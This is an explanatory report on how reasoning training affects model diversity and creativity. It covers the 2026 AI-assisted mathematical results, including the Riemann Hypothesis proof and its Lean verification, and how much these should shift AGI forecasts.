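Think lost most of its variety while learning to imitate two teacher models. Reinforcement learning came afterward and restored a little of it. The finished chat model, Instruct, was no more varied than the finished reasoning model, which suggests that the loss has more to do with training a usable assistant than with reasoning. But the comparison isn't clean, because the developers built Instruct from a version of Think that had already been through the imitation stage.

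RL-Zero's 93% is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that has hardly improved has had little chance to narrow. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On the same problems, the last stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's diversity, so reinforcement learning can narrow a model considerably when one method dominates.

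A base model's answers vary partly because it makes varied mistakes. Training removes those mistakes, so some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, they found that reduced variety among those answers explained less than 10% of the total loss on one programming test, about 60% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following exact instructions.

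When a model's answers really do become less varied, extra inference compute helps it less. Two models each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but one model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking a vote among 16 answers improved the more varied model's accuracy by 15% and the other's by 7%. On the programming test, the chat model did worse than the reasoning model with one attempt (81% against 88%) but better with 16 (98% against 96%).

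Karouzos and colleagues then gave the Think models an empty chain of thought, so that they had to answer at once. Their answers generally did not become more varied, as they should have if writing out the reasoning caused the narrowing, although accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on the tasks with checkable answers. Diversity did rise slightly on tasks that required following exact instructions. It also rose for stories, by 0.046, or about 14% of the diversity lost in training, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the chain of thought may impose a template on the plot.

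The experiment measured only final answers, so it would miss any variety in the chain of thought. A model might consider five approaches and still give the same answer every time. Even so, the result is direct evidence that the narrowing is in the weights and that turning off the thinking does not undo it.

### Does longer thinking produce more ideas?

A person who wants thirty ideas from a model can ask the same question thirty times, or ask once and then keep asking for something different. Training makes the first approach less productive. In the second, the model's earlier suggestions are in its context, and it can use a chain of thought to search for different ones.

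*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested the second approach with 155 open-ended questions chosen by researchers at a US national laboratory, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. The software asked for one idea at a time and showed the model its earlier ideas. An AI judge, o1-mini, rated how well each idea answered the question and how much it resembled the earlier ones, and a separate program measured the similarity in meaning. The run ended at the first idea that was too incoherent or too close to an earlier one. The model's score was the number of ideas it had produced by then.

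Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 ideas without extended thinking and 31 to 35 with it, which is a strong comparison because the model is the same. OpenAI's o3 averaged about 25 and GPT-4o about 10, but those models differ in many other ways. The gains from more thinking levelled off quickly. o3's results differed little between low, medium and high effort. Claude did best with a moderate token limit, though it also used the most reasoning tokens at that limit, about 6,000 per idea.

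The score rewards a model for avoiding failed ideas rather than for having a brilliant one. If each idea passes with the same probability q, the average run has q ÷ (1 − q) ideas. A score of 18 then means that about one idea in 19 fails, and a score of 33 means one in 34. Extended thinking could therefore nearly double the score by letting the model discard repetitive or incoherent ideas before it answers. Mathur and colleagues give much the same explanation. Checking ideas is convergent thinking, but here it helps with divergent thinking by letting the model produce a longer list of different ideas.

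An idea needed only 15 points out of 100 for coherence to pass, and nobody tested whether the ideas were new to science or would work. Relying on an AI judge is another weakness. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), an AI judge rated o3 the most original model on a story-writing task, but the judge's originality scores correlated only 0.2 with human ratings.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning-oriented models gave fewer but more original ideas on a different set of creative tasks. This is compatible with the longer lists in the other study, because that study's software kept prompting the model until it failed. A reasoning model may tend to stop early when allowed to.

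Mathur and colleagues also got more ideas by having several models take turns. A team of the five best models, each seeing the others' ideas, beat any single model. A team chosen to include models from five companies did worse than the best single model, because some were weaker. Combining different models can make up for some of the variety each has lost, but only if all of them are good enough.

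### Thinking and exploring

Exploration involves more than producing ideas on request. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) studies exploration using the game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover new ones. For example, water and fire make steam. There are 720 elements to find, and only about 1.3% of the possible pairs produce anything.

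| Player | Average discoveries in 500 turns |
|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| Humans | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9 |

To explain the gap, Pan and colleagues estimated how much each player's choices depended on uncertainty, which is high for elements the player has rarely tried, and on empowerment, which is high for elements that should lead to many more discoveries. For instance, "human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to one. The conventional models mostly chose what they had tried least and gave almost no weight to empowerment. People relied on both, and o1 relied on both more than people did. Making the conventional models' choices more random raised their scores a little but mostly produced more combinations that didn't work.

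The title refers to an analysis of the larger Llama model, which passes each token through a stack of layers. Pan and colleagues found that an early layer represented uncertainty and the model's choice, while empowerment appeared only near the end of the stack. A conventional model may therefore choose a move before it has computed what the move could lead to. If so, a model that writes out its reasoning first would have an advantage. But Pan and colleagues could not examine o1's internals, so this explanation of its success is plausible but untested. The published version adds a reasoning model from DeepSeek, whose long chains of thought went back over past turns. Pan and colleagues describe these chains of thought as closer to human exploration.

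Players have published the game's recipes online, so o1 may have remembered some of them. The conventional models had probably seen them too, but a chain of thought could have helped o1 recall them. ARC-AGI-3 avoids most of this problem by using invented games, and reasoning models have learned to explore those as well.

All the models in these two studies are old by the standards of late 2026, which makes the results less reliable for estimating how creative current systems are. The results still count against the critics' prediction that reasoning would get in the way of exploring, because it did not do so even in early reasoning models. But the game has a clear aim, to discover as much as possible. The result shows that a model can explore well when exploring is the goal, but it is weak evidence about thinking that has no goal.

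### Stories by current models

Fiction is a good test of originality because a story has no right answer. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, collected 44 prompts from an internet forum, along with stories people had written for them, and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were among the strongest available in early 2026.

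Thennal D K and Hatzel had judges read one story and decide which of two others had the more similar plot. When a model wrote the first story and the other two were by a human and a different model, human judges chose the model's story 91% of the time. The human judges made only 100 comparisons across all types, so the researchers used automatic judges for a much larger set. The automatic judges agreed with the human ones about 80% of the time.

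In that larger set, most models' stories were closer to another story by the same model than to the alternative in 80% to 90% of comparisons. Human stories were closer to another person's story than to a model's in 31% of comparisons.

This is what we would expect if models write the most typical story for each prompt. If the human stories were points spread around a circle and the model's story were the point at the centre, two random human stories would be further from each other than from the model's story two-thirds of the time. The typical story resembles everyone's a little, so a judge who reads only one may find nothing wrong with it, and the lack of variety becomes obvious only when someone reads several.

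The stories may still be good. Thennal D K and Hatzel cite studies in which readers often preferred stories by the best models to human ones. In the Olmo experiment, an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But training also made the stories more alike. The 16 stories for each prompt contained only about 2.6 effectively different ones, down from 6.9 for the base model.

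Thennal D K and Hatzel tried two easy remedies, telling the models what to avoid and making their word choice more random, but neither changed the plots meaningfully. Turning the thinking on or off also had little effect. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes a related experiment in which chains of writers revised a story in turn. When AI did all the writing and revising, the measured diversity rose slightly with each round, but mainly because the wording changed while the plot stayed the same. The human chains began with much more varied stories, which became somewhat more alike with revision.

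Changing the training data looks more promising. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) describes how an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was trained further on examples designed to balance quality and variety. The plots became more diverse as the number of examples rose to 12,000, with no sign of levelling off, and a varied set of examples worked better than one limited to the same kind of task. Llama 3.1 is a conventional model, so sameness in fiction is not unique to reasoning models.

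### Which version of the argument fits the evidence?

Training makes models less varied, and thinking for less time doesn't restore that variety. The evidence that longer thinking makes models less original is much weaker. In the tests of idea generation and exploration, models that reasoned more did better. There are hints that the chain of thought itself narrows the results in story writing and in following exact instructions, but both effects are small.

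Much of the narrowing attributed to reasoning training comes from imitation and preference training, which conventional chatbots also go through. A model may also succeed more often with an unusual method after reasoning training, even if it tries the method less often. Suppose training cuts the share of attempts that use the method from 10% to 4% but raises the method's success rate from 5% to 50%. The share of all attempts that succeed with the method then rises from 0.5% to 2%. If training instead cut the method's share of attempts to 0.01%, the model would succeed with it less often than before, even if the method worked every time.

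Nobody outside the companies knows which of these cases is closer to the truth for the strongest models, because finding out would require comparing them with their base models, which the companies seldom release. The answer matters most for plans that rely on running many copies of one model. If training has narrowed the range of a model's ideas, a thousand copies may make the same few suggestions, where a thousand human scientists would draw on different histories, unless the software running the copies steers them toward different ideas.

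## What do the mathematical and scientific discoveries of 2026 show?

A thousand copies of one model may share the same few ideas, but in 2026 some of those ideas led to solutions to problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. How much these solutions show about the models' abilities depends on what people contributed, how much compute the search used and what evidence shows the answers are correct.

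### From unit distances to Navier–Stokes

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For example, four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side, but the question gets very hard as n grows. According to Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had resolved even a somewhat famous problem.

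Around the start of August, OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra, on problems where it said the main result had not changed for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the model generated the arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. The model also translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

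The compute was cheap. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) read the figure as $2,000 for each problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

The September result was far more expensive. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time under these equations is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI said its agents had proved that it can, in a version of the problem where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The work took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing,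 according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

People had prepared much of the ground. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing the general strategy of using a force to make a fluid break down. The Clay Institute's rules allow it to recognise earlier insights on which a solution crucially depends, and theHigherGeometer (2026), who quoted the rule on Mastodon, imagined the prize going to those two. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were working on closely related problems, published results on the same day as OpenAI, and a public dispute over credit followed. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. (Levent Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic, though he worked on fluids in a personal capacity.)

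Within days, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the institute's process for judging solutions as deliberately unhurried. One reason for caution is that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. When a model translates a written argument into Lean, it can fill a gap with a different argument that works, so the theorem may be true even though the written proof is wrong. In early December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reported that people had still not verified the Navier-Stokes result with as much confidence as the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

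### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, where a group can include several proofs or consequences of the same discovery. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, so people contributed little beyond choosing the problems and preparing the papers.

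If each group settled one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of those it tried. If it also spent about three hours on each failure, it used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per success. Both figures are rough, because groups and problems may not match one to one and the failed attempts may have been longer or shorter.

The proofs were checked unevenly. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after release, after somebody found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Five weeks later, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, noted that many of the results had still not undergone the tests he recommends for AI-written proofs. The release is good evidence that a model can produce new mathematics in quantity,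 but it will take longer to establish how many of the theorems are both correct and new.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Apart from some trivial cases, the hypothesis places every zero on a single line, where the real part of the input is one-half. If it is true, a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x, once x exceeds 2,657, is never wrong by more than

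*√x × ln(x) ÷ 8π*

The estimate is about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, and Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) notes that it is off by only 38,262. The formula allows an error of about 1.1 million. The guarantee matters because it also covers numbers too large to check by counting.

OpenAI's October release had included the partial result that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a region that kept narrowing as the imaginary part grew. In The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says a human who had done this would have received an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

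On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and an unreleased version of Claude had proved the whole hypothesis and a generalised form of it. The October claim therefore also holds, whether or not OpenAI's own argument for it is sound, because if every zero has real part one-half, none has real part above 7/8.

Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no proof in ordinary mathematical prose. He wrote that a written version had run to more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated the figure. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called it a joke and admitted that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

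The starting point, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, was a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have. It constructs a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, many times over. Since a polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even when repeated zeros count separately,

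*number of solutions ≤ degree of the polynomial ÷ number of times each zero repeats*

A polynomial of degree 1,000 whose zeros each repeat 20 times therefore allows at most 50 solutions. Stepanov showed that the zeros repeat by taking derivatives, as in calculus. Whole numbers have no derivative, so nobody could apply the method directly to the primes.

Alpöge's proof replaces the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The chain has about √X lifts, where X is the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to control. When X is a trillion, the chain has about a million lifts.

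Reports disagree about who thought of the chain. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge found the substitute for Stepanov's derivatives, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) also credits Claude with the length. Freedom Bunker credits Claude with the chain itself and says Alpöge only steered the work towards the right setting. Alpöge's own timeline starts with an entry about Stepanov on 6 October, after months of earlier work with Claude, and ends with the finished proof on 16 November.

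In all of these accounts, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude did much of the hardest mathematics. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admitted he had not mastered some of the fields the proof uses. He took his description of those parts from a machine-written summary and warned that it might make no sense. He also works for the company that makes Claude. It listed its shares the day before his announcement, and he acknowledged that people might be cynical about the timing. Others could check the code to see whether the proof is correct, but most of the evidence for how he and Claude divided the work is his own word.

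### What the checkers certified

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. A day after it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four:

1. *Does the formal statement express the real problem?* Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* had described it in 2025, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
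2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step against the basic axioms, accepted the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages.

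The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in all the others. Two of the checkers also have a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument if ordinary set theory is consistent.

The joint statement certified only the original hypothesis. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the University of Waterloo mathematician Rubinstein (2026) also checked the generalised version, which covers relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results behind them.

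On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, so most of the original 17 million lines were unnecessary. They also released a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein reported the next day that the shorter version had passed all his checks, including checks with six kernels.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct. That is true, but it is also true of most long human proofs. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for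 months. Within about eight hours of its posting, people using AI models had reported problems in it. Alpöge's code has passed a stricter test than any referee could apply to a paper of that length.

### Correct but hard to understand

The association's stronger objection is that no human can claim to understand the document or to be responsible for it. A Lean file establishes that each line follows from earlier ones, but it doesn't show which few of its thousands of lines contain a new idea. Even the compact edition would fill about 1,500 pages at 50 lines to a page.

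Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one central inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen claims, none of which it proves outright. A reader can follow how the thirteen claims would imply the hypothesis, but has to rely on the Lean code for the claims themselves.

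Understanding matters because mathematicians value a famous problem partly for the methods they expect its solution to produce. Early in September, the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao described how a company could use enormous amounts of compute to run an entire search internally and keep the process private. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises his warning that such a company might technically solve the problem while adding almost nothing to mathematics. Alpöge's proof avoids part of this danger because anyone can download it and, with enough work, extract its ideas. The reduction to 76,000 lines within five days suggests that AI will also help with that work.

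The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historically significant but said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The rules normally require publication in a recognised journal, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The Lean files alone don't meet the publication requirement, so the earliest date for a prize is probably late 2028. We can't infer much from the delay about whether the proof is right.

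### What does a discovery cost?

Companies' announcements are a poor guide to how reliably compute produces discoveries, because companies choose what to announce. If a company tries a thousand problems and publishes only the ten it solves, those solutions may look cheap even though the whole effort was expensive. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test, a set of 68 open problems, is the best available measure because it counts failures. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems within a fixed budget, and all the attempts together reportedly solved five, at a cost of more than $220,000.

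| Source of results | Problems tried | Solved | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Not disclosed | 10 | About $2,000 for the tokens that found the solutions |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | 372 groups of results | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result |
| FrontierMath Erdős, fixed budget | 68 | 2 | Not comparable |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | 68 | 5 | Over $220,000 |

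Five solutions for $220,000 is $44,000 each, while the August results cost about $200 each. The August problems may have been easier for the model, but the August figure also leaves out failed attempts, which probably explains much of the difference. A mathematician also earns about $44,000 in several months, so on this evidence AI is already a competitive, though not cheap, way to attack open problems.

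The extra attempts raised the share of problems solved from 3% to 7%, which fits the pattern of steady gains from more inference compute. But 63 of the 68 problems remained unsolved. With so few solutions, the test can't show whether more compute would solve the rest or whether they need ideas that the model would almost never produce.

It also doesn't cover the most ambitious efforts. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, an Israeli newspaper's account of a BBC report, cites estimates that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing for problems such as Navier–Stokes and the Riemann Hypothesis. Nobody has published the cost of Alpöge's proof. A cost in the millions would still be low for a result of that importance, but few problems would justify spending that much.

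### Is this creativity?

In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect that "a new type of mathematics has to be created", or that someone must find a new connection between two separate areas. This is a useful standard because he stated it before anyone had a proof to defend or attack.

Readers' findings so far fit the second half of his remark better than the first. According to Torres, Tao's own first impression was that the proof draws on much of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast set of results and conjectures linking number theory to the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Stepanov's method and theta lifts already existed, but using a chain of theta lifts to do the work of Stepanov's method appears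 to be new.

Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a correct and well-understood proof of the Riemann hypothesis would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. He said this before experts had studied the claimed proof. According to Understanding AI, the proof is still too long and rough to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

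In Boden's terms, the proof looks like combinational creativity at an extremely high level. It also looks like exploratory creativity, since the rules of number theory stayed the same. It will also be transformational if understanding it changes how mathematicians think. The connection may turn out to be deep and reorganise the subject, or it may be a trick that works only once.

A sceptic can accept all this and still credit the result to a huge search, in which the models tried enormous numbers of steps, Lean rejected the mistakes, and an expert directed the search. Each part of this explanation has some support. The Navier–Stokes work used a swarm of agents. Lean stops errors from accumulating over a very long argument, because a proof can't continue from a step that fails. And Alpöge, who says he had been planning for this problem since his student days, picked a method that most number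 theorists would not have tried.

But a perfect verifier helps less than it seems to, because Lean can check whether a lemma (an intermediate result) is true but not whether it is useful. There are endless true statements about prime numbers, and nearly all of them are no help in a given proof. An argument with 50 decisions and ten plausible options at each could go in 10^50 ways, so even a search costing billions of dollars could examine only a negligible fraction of them. The model therefore has to propose good steps in the first place. We would call that insight or taste in a human mathematician, and it is odd to withhold the word "creative" from a machine merely because it could also reliably discard its bad ideas.

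Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the Riemann Hypothesis, gives some support to the idea that the search tried an approach people would not have tried. He said in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* that he didn't think any human had been about to find the proof, and that there would be simpler ways to do it. He had read only Alpöge's note at that point. His remark about simpler ways is also consistent with the search explanation, since we would expect a system that can keep going until something works to produce a proof much longer than necessary.

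The steering is harder to dismiss, because Alpöge apparently chose Stepanov's method, which may have been the most creative decision in the project. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician visiting New York University, thought the exchange Alpöge described showed AI working "more like a tool". To separate the contributions, someone could give the same model only the statement of the hypothesis and the same budget, and see whether it chose Stepanov's method by itself.

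The October results come closer to that test, because nearly all of them followed a single prompt. They include Kontorovich's Fields Medal candidate. If even a small share of them are original and correct, expert steering can't be the general explanation for what the models did in 2026, although it may still be essential for the hardest problems. The modest compute per result also counts against brute force as an explanation, since three hours of thinking is much less than a mathematician would spend on a problem worth publishing.

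Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol. Like that move, the discoveries are evidence against the claim that a system given a set goal can't do original work. Gwern's 2025 premise that language models had made no major breakthrough also no longer holds. The discoveries are much weaker evidence that models can choose good questions or do work that no program can check.

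### Discoveries that take longer to check

Software usually can't check scientific claims overnight. A laboratory that runs ten week-long experiments at a time would need about two years to test a thousand ideas. A model that is equally inventive in biology and mathematics can therefore produce far fewer confirmed discoveries in biology. It would also get far fewer reliable biological results to learn from in training.

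How much the model contributed can be just as hard to establish. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group supplied the crucial observation, Claude's role was closer to that of a capable assistant, and the discovery would be weak evidence that a model can make discoveries without such help, even if the enzyme system is real.

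Publishing the prompts would help to resolve disputes like this. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton has urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind each mathematical result. Such disclosure would be even more useful in experimental science, where nobody can reproduce a discovery by running a file.

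In theoretical physics there may be no decisive experiment. An AI-assisted preprint on quantum gravity from November 2026 remains contested. A program could check its algebra, but a theory with correct algebra can still fail to describe nature. The energies at which quantum gravity should become obvious are about 10^15 times higher than those in the largest particle collider, so physicists have to judge such proposals largely by how well they fit with established theory and whether they explain anything new. Experts disagree about both for decades, and a model trained on checkable answers has had little practice at making such judgements.

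## How far should reasoning models move a forecast of general intelligence?

Some forecasts changed within days of the Riemann proof. Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, and it linked the change to the scientific results of late November 2026. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went much further, arguing in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* that AI has now exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field.

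How large a change is reasonable depends on the likelihood ratio of the evidence:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within some period, which is odds of 1 to 3. Evidence that is three times as likely if AGI arrives in that period as if it doesn't raises the odds to 3 to 3, or 50%. Legg went from even odds to about 1.9 to 1. If the November results were his only reason for the change, he treated them as about 1.9 times as likely if minimal AGI arrives before 2028 as if it doesn't.

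A result can't raise a forecast much if the forecaster already expected it. The new probability can be at most the old one divided by the probability the forecaster had given to the result. Someone who gave AGI a 25% chance and a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis an 80% chance could raise their AGI forecast to at most 31% after seeing the proof. Mowshowitz makes the same point without the arithmetic in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. But few people had expected a proof in 2026. A week before the announcement, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a proof in 2035, and in July they had predicted one in the 2040s.

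A surprising result can justify a large change in a forecast, but only if the likelihood ratio is large enough. After the proof, the price on a prediction market implied a chance of over 50% that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. That change requires a likelihood ratio of more than 19. Mowshowitz calls the change an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

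### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the forecaster who went from 25% to 50% sees a second benchmark result that is also three times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. Multiplying by three again gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. This would be correct if the two results were independent given whether AGI is near. Benchmark results rarely are, because one improvement in training raises scores on many tests.

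The forecaster should calculate the second result's ratio given that the first has already happened. Suppose each result alone has a 90% chance if AGI is near and 30% if it isn't. Once the first has happened, the second might have a 95% chance if AGI is near and 80% if it isn't. The second result's ratio is then only 95 ÷ 80 = 1.19, and the forecaster ends up at 54%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics scores all rose partly for the same reasons, so together they count for much less than three independent pieces of evidence. Similarly, several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines in November after reading METR's report on Anthropic, so treating each revision as new evidence counts that report several times. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes a harsher complaint, that people who expect AGI soon keep quoting ever smaller numbers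 to each other. Even if that is unfair, their agreement adds little to the evidence they share.

### If an ability is still missing

Some sceptics accept that models now reason well but think AGI also needs creativity or continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience after training). To see how this changes the ratio, suppose that if AGI isn't near, either progress in reasoning stalls or reasoning keeps improving while another ability is missing. Suppose also that this year's results had a 10% chance in the first case and a 50% chance in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, the results had a 30% chance overall, given that AGI isn't near.

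A forecaster who thinks a missing ability accounts for 90% of the cases where AGI isn't near gets 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%. One who also thinks reasoning would have improved this much anyway might use 90% instead of 50%, which gives 82%.

| View | Chance of the results if AGI is near | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | A 25% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled reasoning and a missing ability are equally likely | 90% | 30% | 3 | 50% |
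| A missing ability is the likely obstacle | 90% | 46% | 2.0 | 39% |
| The same, and the results were expected anyway | 90% | 82% | 1.1 | 27% |

These forecasters would probably also start below 25%. A starting point of 10% and a ratio of 2 give 18%.

Anyone who doubted that models could do original work on set problems should have changed their forecast considerably after the discoveries of 2026. But if someone thinks continual learning is the obstacle to general intelligence, even a very good proof should barely change their forecast, unless reasoning models also speed up the research that would remove that obstacle. METR's report affected forecasts so much because of that possibility.

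### What forecasters expect

Legg's 65% is for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his earlier estimate. It also reports that he expects full AGI, which could also produce things like new scientific theories, to follow three to six years after minimal AGI.

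Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years. Earlier that year he had said three to five, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His "Einstein test" is whether a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

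The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. At the end of 2025 it pushed them back, to the 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved its leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the dates slightly earlier again.

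METR's report caused a much bigger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all the forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Once one exists, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

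The group's simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Its main model gave February 2027 after the group discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate of the current speed-up. Several of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their evidence overlaps too.

Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He also complains that many people who revised their forecasts should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that their research was speeding up. If forecasters can predict that their next revision will be to an earlier date, their current date is too late.

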